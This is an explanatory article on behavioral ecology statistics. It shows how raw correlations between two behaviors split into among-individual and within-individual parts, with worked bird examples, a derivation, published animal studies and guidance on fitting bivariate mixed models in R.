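# Separating among-individual from within-individual behavioral correlations

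## Why a correlation between two behaviors is ambiguous

Two behaviors are correlated when scores on one tend to rise and fall with scores on the other. When researchers measure many animals, such a correlation can come from lasting differences between the animals or from temporary conditions that raise or lower both behaviors at the same time. Behavioral ecologists separate these two sources by measuring every animal several times and fitting a statistical model that estimates a correlation for each source. They developed the method for animals, but the same ambiguity arises with any subjects whose behavior changes from one occasion to the next, including language models.

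In *Individuality, exploration and foraging in hand raised juvenile Great Tits*, Drent and Marchetti (1999) watched young great tits, a common European songbird, explore an unfamiliar environment and react to a novel object. They combined the two results into one score and classified the birds at the two extremes as fast or slow explorers. In pairwise contests, the slow birds seldom started a fight, while the fast ones were more aggressive and usually won.

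Suppose a researcher catches forty wild great tits and scores each bird once. In the morning, the researcher puts a bird in an unfamiliar room and counts how many different perches it visits. In the afternoon, the researcher presents the same bird with a decoy of a rival and counts its attacks. Birds with high counts in the morning also have high counts in the afternoon.

The natural explanation for the correlation is that some great tits are always more aggressive and more exploratory than others. Hunger could also produce exactly the same correlation, even if the birds did not differ in the long run. If a hungry bird searches more widely and fights harder, then those of the forty that happened to be hungry on the day of their tests would score high on both.

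The forty pairs of scores fit both explanations, lasting differences among the birds and hunger on the day, equally well. Each score is the sum of the bird's usual behavior and its departure from the usual that day, and no calculation can separate the two from a single score. Testing four hundred birds once each would only give a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous correlation. Testing the same forty again a month later would help. If lasting differences produced the correlation, the birds that scored highest the first time should mostly score highest again. If hunger produced it, the highest scorers will be whichever birds are hungry at the second test.

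### Three correlations in one set of measurements

Most behavior is a *labile trait*, meaning that the same individual can express it differently from one occasion to the next, unlike the adult length of a leg bone. A *state* is a changeable condition of the individual, such as hunger or stress, that affects behavior while it lasts. Researchers take *repeated measures*, scoring the same individuals on the same behavior on several occasions, to estimate the behavior's *repeatability*, R, which is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences among individuals. R ranges from 0, when all individuals have the same long-run average, to 1, when individuals differ from one another but each behaves the same way at every test. In animal studies R is typically about 0.37, so well over half of the variance in a typical behavior comes from fluctuation around each individual's own average,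 including measurement error.

Repeatability concerns one behavior at a time, but with two behaviors there are three correlations to distinguish. The researcher with forty birds computed the *raw correlation*, r_P, which many authors call the phenotypic correlation. It uses single measurements, without regard to which individual was measured when. The *among-individual* (or between-individual) *correlation*, r_ind, is the correlation between individuals' long-run average levels of the two behaviors. It is positive if birds that are more aggressive than others on average also tend to be more exploratory on average. The *within-individual* (or residual) *correlation*, r_e, is the correlation between departures from an individual's own averages on the same occasions. It is positive if a bird tends to explore more than it usually does on days when it attacks more than it usually does. The raw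 correlation is a mixture of the other two, in proportions that depend on how repeatable the behaviors are.

A *behavioral syndrome* is a nonzero among-individual correlation between behaviors. Han and Dingemanse (2015), in *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*, give the link between aggression and boldness as the most widely documented example: individuals that are on average more aggressive toward their own species are also on average bolder toward predators and more active. They use "personality" for repeatable differences in behavior, so a population can have personality in two behaviors without a syndrome connecting them.

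The among-individual and within-individual correlations can even have opposite signs. The table below shows four invented birds. Each cell lists a bird's aggression score, its exploration score, and the state of its stomach at that visit.

| Bird | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 (full) | 4, 7 (middling) | 7, 10 (hungry) | 4, 7 |
| B | 8, 9 (hungry) | 2, 3 (full) | 5, 6 (middling) | 5, 6 |
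| C | 6, 5 (middling) | 9, 8 (hungry) | 3, 2 (full) | 6, 5 |
| D | 10, 7 (hungry) | 7, 4 (middling) | 4, 1 (full) | 7, 4 |

Average aggression rises from 4 to 7 down the last column while average exploration falls from 7 to 4, so the among-individual correlation is −1. Within each row, hunger adds three points to both scores and a full stomach subtracts three from both, so the within-individual correlation is +1. Scores vary much more with hunger than they do between birds (R is only about 0.17 for each behavior, taking the averages as the birds' true levels), so the raw correlation over all twelve pairs of scores is also positive, at +0.66.

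A researcher who visited only once would have found a correlation of +0.77 on the first visit, +0.59 on the second or +0.94 on the third. Any of these would have suggested that more aggressive birds explore more. But over the long run, bird D is the most aggressive of the four and explores the least.

Real measurements are noisier than this. An average over three visits still includes some chance variation from those visits, so researchers estimate the two correlations with a statistical model instead of calculating them directly from the averages.

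### What depends on the difference

Much of the interest in behavioral syndromes comes from the idea that an animal's behavior in one situation carries over to others, sometimes harmfully. *Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004), the review that set out the idea for ecologists, uses the term "behavioral type" for an individual's position within a syndrome, such as more or less aggressive. One of its examples is a fishing spider in which some females apparently attack every male that approaches and so never mate. The researchers who studied the spider suggested that natural selection had favored voracious young females because food was short, and that the voracity persisted into adulthood, when it prevents some females from mating.

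That explanation needs an among-individual correlation, meaning that the females that feed voraciously over the long run must also be the ones that attack males. If feeding and attacks on males rose together only because a hungry female does more of both, there would be no over-aggressive type of female to explain, and feeding the females would stop the attacks. Even a strong raw correlation between the two behaviors would fit either account.

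The difference also matters for prediction. On the first visit, bird D was the most aggressive of the four and explored more than the average bird, but it doesn't go on exploring more than the others. Treating the raw correlation as a fact about types of bird would therefore lead to a wrong prediction. The within-individual correlation instead predicts that if D is more aggressive than usual this morning, it is probably also more exploratory than usual this morning. This doesn't help predict D's behavior next month unless one also knows how hungry D will be then.

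A correlation between two behaviors also doesn't show whether the link is heritable. Offspring inherit genes, but not temporary states such as hunger. Han and Dingemanse explain that even among-individual correlations can have genetic or environmental causes. A genetic correlation arises when one gene affects several behaviors, or when genes for one behavior tend to occur together with genes for another. An environmental correlation arises when a lasting circumstance, such as how well an animal ate early in life, permanently affects several behaviors. So even a well-established syndrome may not be heritable, and measuring how much of it is requires data on relatives or a breeding experiment. Sih and colleagues describe such an experiment in great tits, in which four generations of artificial selection produced one line of fast, bold birds and another of slow, shy ones, showing that genes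 contribute to these differences.

When a correlation is partly genetic, it affects how a population can evolve. If the same genes raise both aggression and exploration, selection for birds that are aggressive but not exploratory will act slowly, because increases in aggression also bring increases in exploration. Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, estimated the size of this constraint. They collected 35 published tables of genetic variances and covariances among behaviors, from 15 studies of birds, fish, insects and other animals, and computed a measure called autonomy for each. Autonomy equals 1 when correlations between traits do not limit the response to selection, and 0 when a population cannot respond at all in at least one direction. The average was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08, or about a one-third loss in the ability to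 respond. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 studies. A correlation due entirely to passing hunger would not constrain evolution in this way, but a raw correlation does not show whether its source is genetic or temporary.

In *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components of phenotypic correlations*, Garamszegi and Herczeg (2012) point out that individuals may differ in how they respond to hunger or stress, and that these differences may be heritable. Selection could then act on how behaviors change together within individuals, which makes the within-individual correlation worth studying in its own right. This seems right, but a syndrome requires some birds to be consistently more aggressive and more exploratory than others, and a bird does not inherit that consistent position by inheriting a strong response to hunger.

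### Where the distinction came from

Researchers in other disciplines met this problem long before behavioral ecologists did. In 1950 the American sociologist William Robinson compared immigration and literacy in the United States, first state by state and then person by person. States with more immigrants had higher average literacy, yet immigrants were on average less literate than other residents (retold in Charpentier 2025, *When Numbers Mislead Us*). Robinson warned against drawing conclusions about people from figures about states. In animal studies, the individual bird corresponds to the state and the single test to the person. Bird averages can then have one relationship and the tests within each bird another, as in the table above.

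Quantitative geneticists, who study the inheritance of traits that vary by degree, had a formula for the split by 1961, when Searle divided the raw correlation between two traits into a part due to the animals' inherited values and a residual part. He was thinking of traits that an animal expresses only once, but the same algebra holds for a bird's long-run averages and its daily departures from them. Social scientists arrived at an equivalent formula for people in groups, such as pupils in schools, and Snijders and Bosker included it in their 1999 textbook on multilevel analysis, the statistics of measurements nested inside larger units.

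So the tools existed when ecologists took up behavioral syndromes in the early 2000s, and early definitions correctly described syndromes as correlations among individuals. Sih and colleagues wrote in 2004 of correlated behaviors "reflecting between-individual consistency in behavior". In 2007, Bell defined a syndrome through correlated differences in individuals' rank order, which makes little sense unless the ranks are fairly stable. Some of the early evidence also went beyond raw correlations. By comparing full siblings, researchers had found that streamside salamanders' activity levels with and without signs of a predatory fish were genetically correlated.

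Many researchers measured each animal once per behavior, found a correlation, and reported a syndrome. In 2017, Brommer and Class wrote in *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes* that biologists still commonly recognized syndromes from raw correlations, and they warned that work on the two levels may lead to opposite inferences about the same syndrome. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, a study that followed behavior as the birds grew up, criticizes research that describes personality and syndromes at a single point in time. It also cites a meta-analysis in which the raw correlation between behaviors averaged 0.264. That average could come from strong syndromes weakened by day-to-day noise, but it could equally come from no syndromes at all and a moderate tendency for temporary states to change behaviors together. Dochtermann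 (2021), in *The role of trade-offs and feedbacks in shaping integrated plasticity and behavioral correlations*, argues that raw correlations between behaviors owe more to reversible changes within individuals than to syndromes.

The current definition of a behavioral syndrome took hold through a dispute over a measure called syndrome deviation. Herczeg and Garamszegi proposed the measure early in 2012 to score how far an individual falls from the pattern that a perfect correlation between behaviors would produce. Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa (2012) replied in *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation' in understanding their evolution* that a measure based on raw correlations would mix among-individual and within-individual correlations. They defined a behavioral syndrome as the among-individual correlation alone. The within-individual correlation reflects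 states such as hunger, and anyone studying syndromes has to separate it out first by measuring the same animals repeatedly. Dochtermann and Dingemanse adopted this definition in 2013 and also credited it to a 2010 paper.

Garamszegi and Herczeg answered within weeks. They accepted that the two components may have different biological meanings, and that someone using single measurements could mistake one for the other. They added that they had never equated syndromes with raw correlations. But they doubted whether ecologists could separate the two components with the number of animals and tests they can realistically manage.

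## How the raw correlation splits into two parts

How much a raw correlation can mislead depends on how repeatable the two behaviors are. A short derivation, using little more than the definition of a covariance, gives the exact relation between the raw, among-individual and within-individual correlations. Each step can be checked against the four invented birds in the table above.

### The derivation

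Any score is the sum of three terms: the population mean, the difference between the bird's long-run average and that mean, and the bird's departure from its own average on the day of the test. For aggression (x) and exploration (y), this gives

x = μ_x + i_x + e_x

y = μ_y + i_y + e_y

where μ is the population mean, i the individual deviation and e the occasion deviation. Both behaviors in the table have a mean of 5.5. Bird D's aggression score of 10 on the first visit is 5.5 + 1.5 + 3, because D averages 1.5 points above the population and hunger added three points that day. Its exploration score of 7 is 5.5 − 1.5 + 3.

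The covariance of two behaviors is the average, over all measurements, of the product of their deviations from the population means. Each deviation now has two parts, i and e, so multiplying them out gives four terms:

cov(x, y) = cov(i_x, i_y) + cov(i_x, e_y) + cov(e_x, i_y) + cov(e_x, e_y)

The two middle terms pair the individual deviation in one behavior with the occasion deviation in the other, and both are zero. A bird's individual deviation is the same at every visit, while its occasion deviations average zero, since they are departures from the bird's own average. For bird D, i_x is always 1.5 and e_y is 3, then 0, then −3. The products are 4.5, 0 and −4.5, which add up to nothing, and the same happens for every other bird. That leaves

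cov(x, y) = cov(i_x, i_y) + cov(e_x, e_y)

For the four birds, the among-individual covariance is −1.25 and the within-individual covariance is 6, for a total of 4.75. The variance of x, which is its covariance with itself, splits the same way into 1.25 among birds and 6 within them, for a total of 7.25. The variance of y has the same values.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Since R_x is the among-individual share of the variance in x, the standard deviation of i_x is √R_x times that of x, and the standard deviation of e_x is √(1−R_x) times that of x. The among-individual covariance is r_ind times the standard deviations of i_x and i_y, and the within-individual covariance is r_e times those of e_x and e_y. Substituting these and dividing by the standard deviations of x and y gives

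r_P = r_ind·√(R_x·R_y) + r_e·√((1−R_x)(1−R_y))

For the four birds, R is 1.25/7.25, or 0.17, for both behaviors. The formula gives −1 × 0.17 + 1 × 0.83 = 0.66, which is the raw correlation over the twelve pairs of scores.

### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on two assumptions: that the individual and occasion deviations simply add up, and that they are independent of each other.

Additivity means that hunger shifts every bird's score by the same amount. Suppose instead that hunger raises one bird's aggression from 3 to 5 and another's from 3 to 9. The two birds score the same when full but differ by four points when hungry. The formula would still describe any particular mix of hungry and full days, but R and r_ind would change with the mix, so neither would be a fixed property of the population. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) point out in *The repeatability of behaviour*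 that a behavior can change a lot with the environment and still be repeatable, provided all individuals respond alike. Estimates of repeatability suffer most when individuals respond differently.

Independence means that a bird's individual deviation is unrelated to its occasion deviations. Over a bird's whole life this is true by definition, because occasion deviations are departures from the bird's own average. It can fail for the occasions on which a researcher tests the bird. Suppose shy birds enter a baited trap only when they are very hungry, while bold birds enter it on any day. In the resulting sample, low individual deviations go together with high occasion deviations, so the two middle terms of the covariance are no longer zero. Recatching the same birds in the same traps would not help, because the shy ones would be hungry every time and their hungry behavior would be mistaken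 for their usual behavior.

### How repeatability sets the weights

When the two behaviors are equally repeatable, the formula weights the among-individual correlation by their repeatability, R, and the within-individual correlation by 1 − R. The two correlations count equally at R = 0.5. Most behaviors have a repeatability below 0.5, so the within-individual correlation usually counts for more.

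The typical repeatability of 0.37 comes from Bell and her coauthors, who averaged 759 published estimates from 114 studies of 98 species. The 95% confidence interval is narrow (0.36 to 0.38) only because there are so many estimates. Repeatability varied widely between behaviors. Aggression, mating behavior and habitat choice were among the most repeatable, and activity, migration and mate preference were among the least. Courtship and mate preference together supplied 475 of the estimates, so they strongly influence the average. The average is a reasonable default for a behavior whose repeatability is unknown, but a poor substitute for measuring it.

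The table below applies the formula to four invented cases.

| R (both behaviors) | r_ind | r_e | Among-individual part | Within-individual part | r_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.37 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.37 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

The top two rows have the same raw correlation of 0.30. In one population, it comes almost entirely from a fairly strong syndrome. In the other, the syndrome is weak and most of the correlation comes from temporary changes in individuals' states.

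In the third row, the syndrome and the raw correlation have opposite signs, as they did for the four birds. If the negative syndrome were about twice as strong, it would cancel the raw correlation. At this repeatability, an r_ind of −0.85 and an r_e of 0.5 give an r_P of almost exactly zero. The absence of a raw correlation is therefore weak evidence against a syndrome.

In the last row, the occasion deviations are uncorrelated, and the raw correlation has the right sign but is much too small. Day-to-day variation in each behavior acts as noise, so a syndrome with a correlation of 0.5 produces a raw correlation of only 0.19. Ecologists call the assumption that r_P can stand in for r_ind the individual gambit. The gambit is safest in this case, at least if only the sign matters.

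With R at 0.37 for both behaviors, the formula shows that the average raw correlation of 0.264 mentioned earlier implies an r_ind of about 0.71 if r_e is zero, or an r_e of about 0.42 if there is no syndrome (r_ind = 0).

When one behavior is much more repeatable than the other, the weights no longer add up to 1. *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, a study that followed 118 estuarine crocodiles over ten years, gives a repeatability of 0.37 for daily activity and 0.13 for sociability. The among-individual weight is therefore 0.22 and the within-individual weight is 0.74. Even a perfect negative among-individual correlation would contribute only −0.22 to the raw correlation.

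The imbalance is larger among wild male African elephants. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports repeatabilities of 0.14 for aggression and 0.17 for affiliation (friendly behavior toward other elephants). These give a within-individual weight of 0.84 and an among-individual weight of 0.15. The social event at which observers recorded an elephant accounted for 27% of the variance in aggression and 21% in affiliation, more than the elephant's identity did in either case. A raw correlation between the two behaviors would therefore mostly reflect differences between occasions and give little information about which elephants are generally aggressive or friendly.

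### Why one measurement per animal is not enough

If each bird is measured only once, a researcher can calculate five quantities: the mean and variance of each of the two behaviors, and their covariance. The model behind the formula has eight unknowns: the two means, plus two variances and a covariance both among and within individuals. Infinitely many combinations of values for these unknowns fit the five quantities exactly.

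Borrowing repeatabilities from earlier studies is not enough to separate the two correlations. Suppose a researcher takes R to be 0.37 for both behaviors and finds a raw correlation of 0.3. This gives one equation, 0.37r_ind + 0.63r_e = 0.3, with two unknowns. The only other constraint is that both correlations must lie between −1 and 1. If r_e were 1, r_ind would be −0.89, and if r_e were −0.11, r_ind would be 1. The among-individual correlation could therefore be anything from −0.89 to 1.

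The raw correlation settles the sign of r_ind only when it is larger than the within-individual part could be. At R = 0.37, the raw correlation would have to exceed 0.63, and few raw correlations between behaviors are that strong. At R = 0.8, it would only have to exceed 0.2. Single measurements are therefore much less of a problem in studies of bones or wings, which hardly change from day to day in an adult.

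With a second measurement, researchers can separate the two parts by pairing scores from different occasions, such as each bird's aggression in March and its exploration in April. If hunger in March is unrelated to hunger in April, the two occasion deviations are uncorrelated, and the covariance between the March and April scores equals cov(i_x, i_y). Subtracting this from the covariance between scores on the same occasion leaves cov(e_x, e_y). In practice, researchers fit a mixed model, which uses all the pairs at once.

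The argument fails if a state lasts from one test to the next. If a bird is short of food for a whole week and is tested on Monday and Thursday, it will score high both times, and the shortage will look like part of its individual deviation. Bell and her coauthors expected repeatability to be higher over short intervals, partly because an animal is more likely to be in a similar state at both tests. Once they excluded two unusually large studies, they did find that behaviors measured again within a year were more repeatable than those measured again after a longer gap. So "individual" in these formulas means stable over the period of the study, and a lasting state can raise or lower r_ind just as a lasting difference in temperament can.

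### Hidden trade-offs

Biologists had reason to worry about opposing correlations well before they studied behavioral syndromes. Traits that draw on the same limited supply of food or energy are often positively correlated in real populations, even though they should trade off against each other.

Van Noordwijk and de Jong (1986), in *Acquisition and allocation of resources*, explained this with a model in which an animal acquires some amount of a resource and divides it between two uses. Suppose three birds each have 10 units of food and divide them between eggs and body reserves as 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and 3 and 7. Across the birds, eggs and reserves are perfectly negatively correlated. If the birds instead have 6, 10 and 14 units and each divides its food equally, the amounts are 3 and 3, 5 and 5, and 7 and 7. The correlation is then perfectly positive, even though each unit put into eggs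 is still unavailable for reserves. In general, the sign of the correlation depends on whether animals differ more in how much they acquire or in how they divide it.

Biologists often call this the "big houses, big cars" problem. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but rich families can spend more on both. Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Of Uberfleas and Krakens*, use the model as an example of contrasting processes at the two levels. Some animals acquire more resources than others and so do better in every respect, which produces a positive among-individual correlation. The trade-off is then easier to find within individuals. A bird that lays more eggs than it usually does in a year ends that season with smaller reserves than usual. If r_ind is 0.6, r_e is −0.5 and R is 0.5 for both traits, the raw correlation is only 0.05, and someone with one measurement per bird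 would conclude that eggs and reserves are unrelated.

Careau and Wilson used a more familiar example, writing, in a conference abstract, *Detecting Performance Trade-offs Using Multivariate Mixed Models* (2017). People tend to make more mistakes when they write faster than usual. But people differ greatly in skill, and the best writers are both quick and accurate, so a comparison across people can hide the trade-off within each person.

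Careau and Wilson argue that athletic performance may have the opposite structure, in which variation within individuals masks a trade-off among them. They simulated a population of Krakens, giant mythical squid that must be good at both swimming and sinking ships. Slender Krakens swim faster and broad ones are stronger, so a Kraken that is better than others at one task is on average worse at the other. But each Kraken swims faster and hits harder when it is in good physical condition. The among-individual correlation is therefore negative and the within-individual correlation is positive, as in the third row of the table of cases.

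Careau, Agnani and colleagues (2025) describe two real examples of this pattern in *The behaviour–performance continuum*. Decathletes and heptathletes who were better at throwing, jumping or running tended to be worse at the others, but each athlete's results in different events tended to rise and fall together. Wild white-footed mice with a stronger grip were slower sprinters, but within individual mice, grip strength and sprint speed tended to rise together.

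Masking can therefore arise at either level, depending on how long the differences in resources last. If some birds hold rich territories all their lives, the extra food raises r_ind and can hide a trade-off within individuals. If every bird has rich years and poor years, the extra food raises r_e instead and can hide a trade-off among individuals. Van Noordwijk and de Jong's argument works in both cases, but a researcher looking for the trade-off has to examine r_e in the first and r_ind in the second.

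Many studies of performance discard most of their repeated measurements. Careau and colleagues report that researchers who chase a lizard down a racetrack several times usually keep only its fastest run, on the grounds that slower runs reflect a lack of motivation. Careau and Wilson found in simulations that these personal bests give biased correlations, and that the bias is especially severe when some individuals have more trials than others. An animal with more trials has more chances to do unusually well at both tasks, which by itself raises the correlation between best scores. Averaging over trials would avoid this particular problem, although the averages would still contain some of the occasion deviations.

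### Separating genes from lasting circumstances

The among-individual part can itself be divided, because a bird's long-run average depends on both its genes and its history. Dochtermann, Schwab and Sih (2015), in *The contribution of additive genetic variation to personality variation*, write the variance among individuals as the sum of three components:

V_ind = V_A + V_D + V_PE

V_A, the additive genetic variance, comes from gene variants whose effects add up, so parents pass these effects on predictably to their offspring. V_D comes from dominance, where the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. V_PE comes from permanent environmental effects, such as parental care or nutrition early in life. Temporary effects such as hunger belong to the within-individual variance, along with most measurement error.

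Heritability, h², is V_A as a share of the total variance, and R is V_ind as a share of the same total. Dividing h² by R therefore gives the fraction of the lasting differences among individuals that is due to additive genetic effects. Dochtermann and colleagues found 70 cases, in ten studies, in which researchers had estimated both h² and R from the same data. Heritability averaged 0.14 and repeatability 0.29, and they estimated the ratio at 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.70). So a behavior can have low heritability even though about half of the lasting differences in it are genetic. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because they discarded 23 cases in which heritability came out above repeatability. These probably were estimation errors, as they assumed, but errors in the other direction mostly stayed in the data.

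Correlations divide in the same way. Let r_A be the correlation between the two behaviors' additive genetic values, r_PE the correlation between their permanent environmental effects, and p² what remains of R after subtracting h². (Dominance then falls under p², and geneticists usually assume that it is small.) If genetic and permanent environmental effects add up and are independent of each other, the derivation above goes through with one more term:

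r_P = r_A·√(h²_x·h²_y) + r_PE·√(p²_x·p²_y) + r_e·√((1−R_x)(1−R_y))

With Dochtermann and colleagues' average values for both behaviors, the weights are 0.14 for the genetic correlation, 0.15 for the permanent environmental correlation and 0.71 for the within-individual correlation. A genetic correlation of 0.5 would then add only 0.07 to the raw correlation. The genetic and permanent environmental parts can have opposite signs, so the among-individual correlation, r_ind, may be close to zero even when genes link the two behaviors.

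Separating r_A from r_PE takes data on relatives as well as repeated measurements, because both correlations contribute to the same long-run averages. Even then, the estimates can be very uncertain. *A quantitative trait locus analysis of personality in wild bighorn sheep* reports a genetic correlation between docility and boldness of −0.36 ± 0.34 and a permanent environmental correlation of 0.20 ± 0.70. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, so their opposite signs are only weak evidence that the two parts partly cancel out. The permanent environmental correlation was bound to be imprecise because permanent environmental effects explained very little of the variation in boldness, leaving little variation that could correlate with docility.

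## Estimating both correlations with a bivariate mixed model

Behavioral ecologists usually estimate r_ind and r_e together by fitting one regression, a bivariate mixed model, to both behaviors. A *mixed model* estimates average effects together with the variances and covariances of individuals' deviations, and a *bivariate* one has two response variables, here the two behaviors. *Quantifying individual variation in behaviour* (Dingemanse and Dochtermann, 2013), a widely recommended guide, explains how mixed models divide variances and correlations into among-individual and within-individual parts.

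### The model

For bird j at test t, the model is

x_jt = b_x + fixed effects on x + i_xj + e_xjt

y_jt = b_y + fixed effects on y + i_yj + e_yjt

The i and e terms are the individual and occasion deviations used in the derivation above. A baseline b plus *fixed effects* now replaces the population mean μ. Fixed effects are influences, such as sex or season, that have the same coefficient for the whole population. Each deviation is now relative to the value expected for a bird of that sex in that season.

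The model treats each bird's pair of individual deviations, i_x and i_y, as a draw from a bivariate normal distribution with a mean of zero. It treats the pair of occasion deviations at each test in the same way. Each distribution has its own 2×2 covariance matrix, with variances on the diagonal and the covariance in the other two cells:

```
Individuals:   V_ind,x   C_ind         Residuals:   V_e,x   C_e
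               C_ind     V_ind,y                    C_e     V_e,y
```

Each correlation comes from its own matrix:

r_ind = C_ind / √(V_ind,x · V_ind,y)

r_e = C_e / √(V_e,x · V_e,y)

A bird's aggression at one test and its exploration at another covary only through C_ind, so repeated tests make it possible to estimate the two matrices separately. Fitting the model means finding the variances and covariances that best match all the scores at once.

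Houslay and Wilson (2017), in *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology*, provide worked tutorials with simulated data on an invented animal, the wild haggis of the Scottish Highlands. The data contain boldness and exploration scores for 80 male haggis, each tested four times. After standardizing both behaviors, they obtained these estimates:

| | Among individuals | Within individuals |
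|---|---|---|
| Variance in exploration | 0.286 | 0.718 |
| Variance in boldness | 0.373 | 0.627 |
| Covariance | 0.088 | 0.326 |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.49 |

For example, r_ind is 0.088/√(0.286 × 0.373), or 0.27. The two covariances sum to 0.414, and since the total variances are both about 1, the raw correlation is about 0.41. The within-individual covariance accounts for nearly four-fifths of it.

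### Preparing the data and choosing fixed effects

The data table needs one row per test, with columns for the animal's identity, the test number, both scores, and anything else that might affect the scores. The haggis table has 320 rows. The model treats the two scores in a row as coming from the same occasion and estimates C_e from these pairs.

Depending on the experiment, the two scores in a row may not come from the same occasion. Wu, Rutschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐ and state‐dependent covariation of risk‐averse and escape behavior*, chased adult common lizards down a track on days 6, 10 and 16 of captivity. On days 8, 11 and 17 they measured how long the lizards hid after a simulated attack. If a row pairs day 6 with day 8, only states that last about two days can contribute to r_e. A brief fright on day 6 would change only the first score. This timing does not bias r_ind,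 but it means we can learn little about short-lived states from r_e.

Each fixed effect removes variation from one or both of the matrices, so the choice of fixed effects changes what the correlations mean. Houslay and Wilson included the test number, which removes any tendency for all haggis to become bolder and more exploratory as they get used to being tested. Without it, this shared change would have increased r_e. They also included body size. The variation this removes is mostly lasting differences between animals, so their r_ind describes how boldness and exploration are correlated among haggis of the same size. They note that other researchers might reasonably leave size out.

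Including or omitting a fixed effect such as sex can change r_ind considerably. Hertel and Niemelä (2020), in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data*, analyzed the weekly movements of 35 African elephants in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Their measures included the average distance walked per day and turn-angle correlation, which is high when an elephant's movements center on one area and low when it explores more widely. Males scored lower than females on both. With sex as a fixed effect, r_ind between the two measures was −0.03. If half the elephants were male, leaving sex out would have raised it to about 0.24, because the difference between the sexes would have counted as a difference among individuals.

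Season mainly affected the within-individual covariance matrix. In the dry season the elephants walked less and their turn-angle correlation was higher, so season shifted the two measures in opposite directions. With month as a fixed effect, r_e was 0.26. Without it, r_e would have been roughly 0.18, assuming that Hertel and Niemelä tracked the elephants evenly through the year.

A researcher who measures a state directly can also include it as a fixed effect. In the table of four invented birds, including hunger would explain all of the within-individual variation and leave no residual correlation to estimate. This helps identify what causes r_e, but an r_e estimated with hunger in the model is not comparable with one estimated without it.

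Some influences vary both among and within individuals. Suppose some birds are tested mostly on warm days. A researcher who estimates a single coefficient for temperature assumes that behavior differs as much between birds tested in warm and cool weather as it does between one bird's warm and cool days. In *A simple method for distinguishing within- versus between-subject effects using mixed models*, van de Pol and Wright recommend within-subject centering to avoid this assumption. The researcher replaces temperature with two variables, the bird's average test temperature and that day's departure from the average, and estimates a coefficient for each.

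### Fitting the model and checking the fit

There are two common ways to fit the model. One is *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), which finds the variances and covariances that make the data most probable, after allowing for the fixed effects also being estimates. Ordinary maximum likelihood does not allow for this and tends to underestimate the variances, for the same reason that a sample variance is too small when one divides by n instead of n − 1. Houslay and Wilson used ASReml-R, a commercial package for the R programming language, for their REML analysis. They suggest that relying on lme4, another R package, has held many ecologists back because ecologists use it to model one behavior at a time.

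A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities chosen before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior* distribution. The software draws thousands of samples from the posterior. Each sample contains a full set of variances and covariances, so one can calculate r_ind for every sample and see how much it varies.

Two free R packages, MCMCglmm and brms, fit bivariate models in this way. In brms, a model for the great tits could look like this:

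```r
fit <- brm(
  bf(mvbind(aggression, exploration) ~ test_number + sex + (1 | p | bird)) +
    set_rescor(TRUE),
  data = birds, family = gaussian(), chains = 4
)
summary(fit)
```

The `mvbind` term lists the two behaviors, which the researcher should standardize first. The fixed effects follow the tilde. The term `(1 | p | bird)` gives each bird its own deviation in each behavior. The arbitrary label `p` links the two deviations, and without it brms would fit them as unrelated and not estimate r_ind. `set_rescor(TRUE)` makes brms estimate the residual correlation. In the output, r_ind appears as `cor` under the heading for birds, and r_e appears as `rescor`.

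Hertel and Niemelä fitted a model of this kind to the elephants, with a third measure, residence time, which is the average time an elephant stayed within a small circle. The last column of the table gives the raw correlation, calculated from their estimates, after removing the effects of sex and season.

| Measures | r_ind (95% interval) | r_e (95% interval) | Implied r_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and turn-angle correlation | −0.03 (−0.37 to 0.30) | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.29) | 0.18 |
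| Distance and residence time | −0.42 (−0.68 to −0.08) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | −0.06 |
| Turn-angle correlation and residence time | 0.22 (−0.11 to 0.53) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.09) | −0.04 |

The only clear among-individual correlation is between distance and residence time. Elephants that walk farther than others also make shorter stays, but the raw correlation between the two measures is close to zero. The pair of measures with the largest raw correlation has no detectable among-individual correlation.

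The intervals for r_ind are about ten times as wide as those for r_e, because the model estimates r_ind from only 35 elephants but r_e from 3,759 weekly records. Hertel and Niemelä go too far in concluding that distance and turn-angle correlation are not linked at the individual level, since an interval from −0.37 to 0.30 is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. The residual correlations also call for some caution, because all three measures come from the same GPS positions and an error in a position could affect more than one of them.

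Priors matter most when there are few individuals. With two behaviors, the default prior in brms makes all values of r_ind between −1 and 1 equally likely. Houslay and Wilson chose an MCMCglmm prior meant to have little influence, and they advise refitting the model with different priors to see whether the results change. Their Bayesian estimate of r_ind for the haggis was 0.24, close to the REML estimate of 0.27.

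Each posterior sample depends on the one before, so a researcher has to check that the software has run long enough. A plot of the samples in order should look like steady noise with no trend. Wu and colleagues ran MCMCglmm for 2.1 million steps, discarded the first 100,000 and kept every thousandth step after that, which left 2,000 samples. They checked that the correlation between successive samples was below 0.1. The output from brms includes an *effective sample size*, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative, and *Rhat*, which compares separate runs and should be very close to 1. For the elephants, Rhat was 1.00 for all three among-individual correlations, and the effective sample sizes were above 1,000.

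These checks show only that the software has found the posterior. Researchers also plot the residuals against the fitted values to see whether the model suits the data. For example, if animals with high individual deviations also tend to have high residuals, this violates the model's assumption that the two kinds of deviation are independent.

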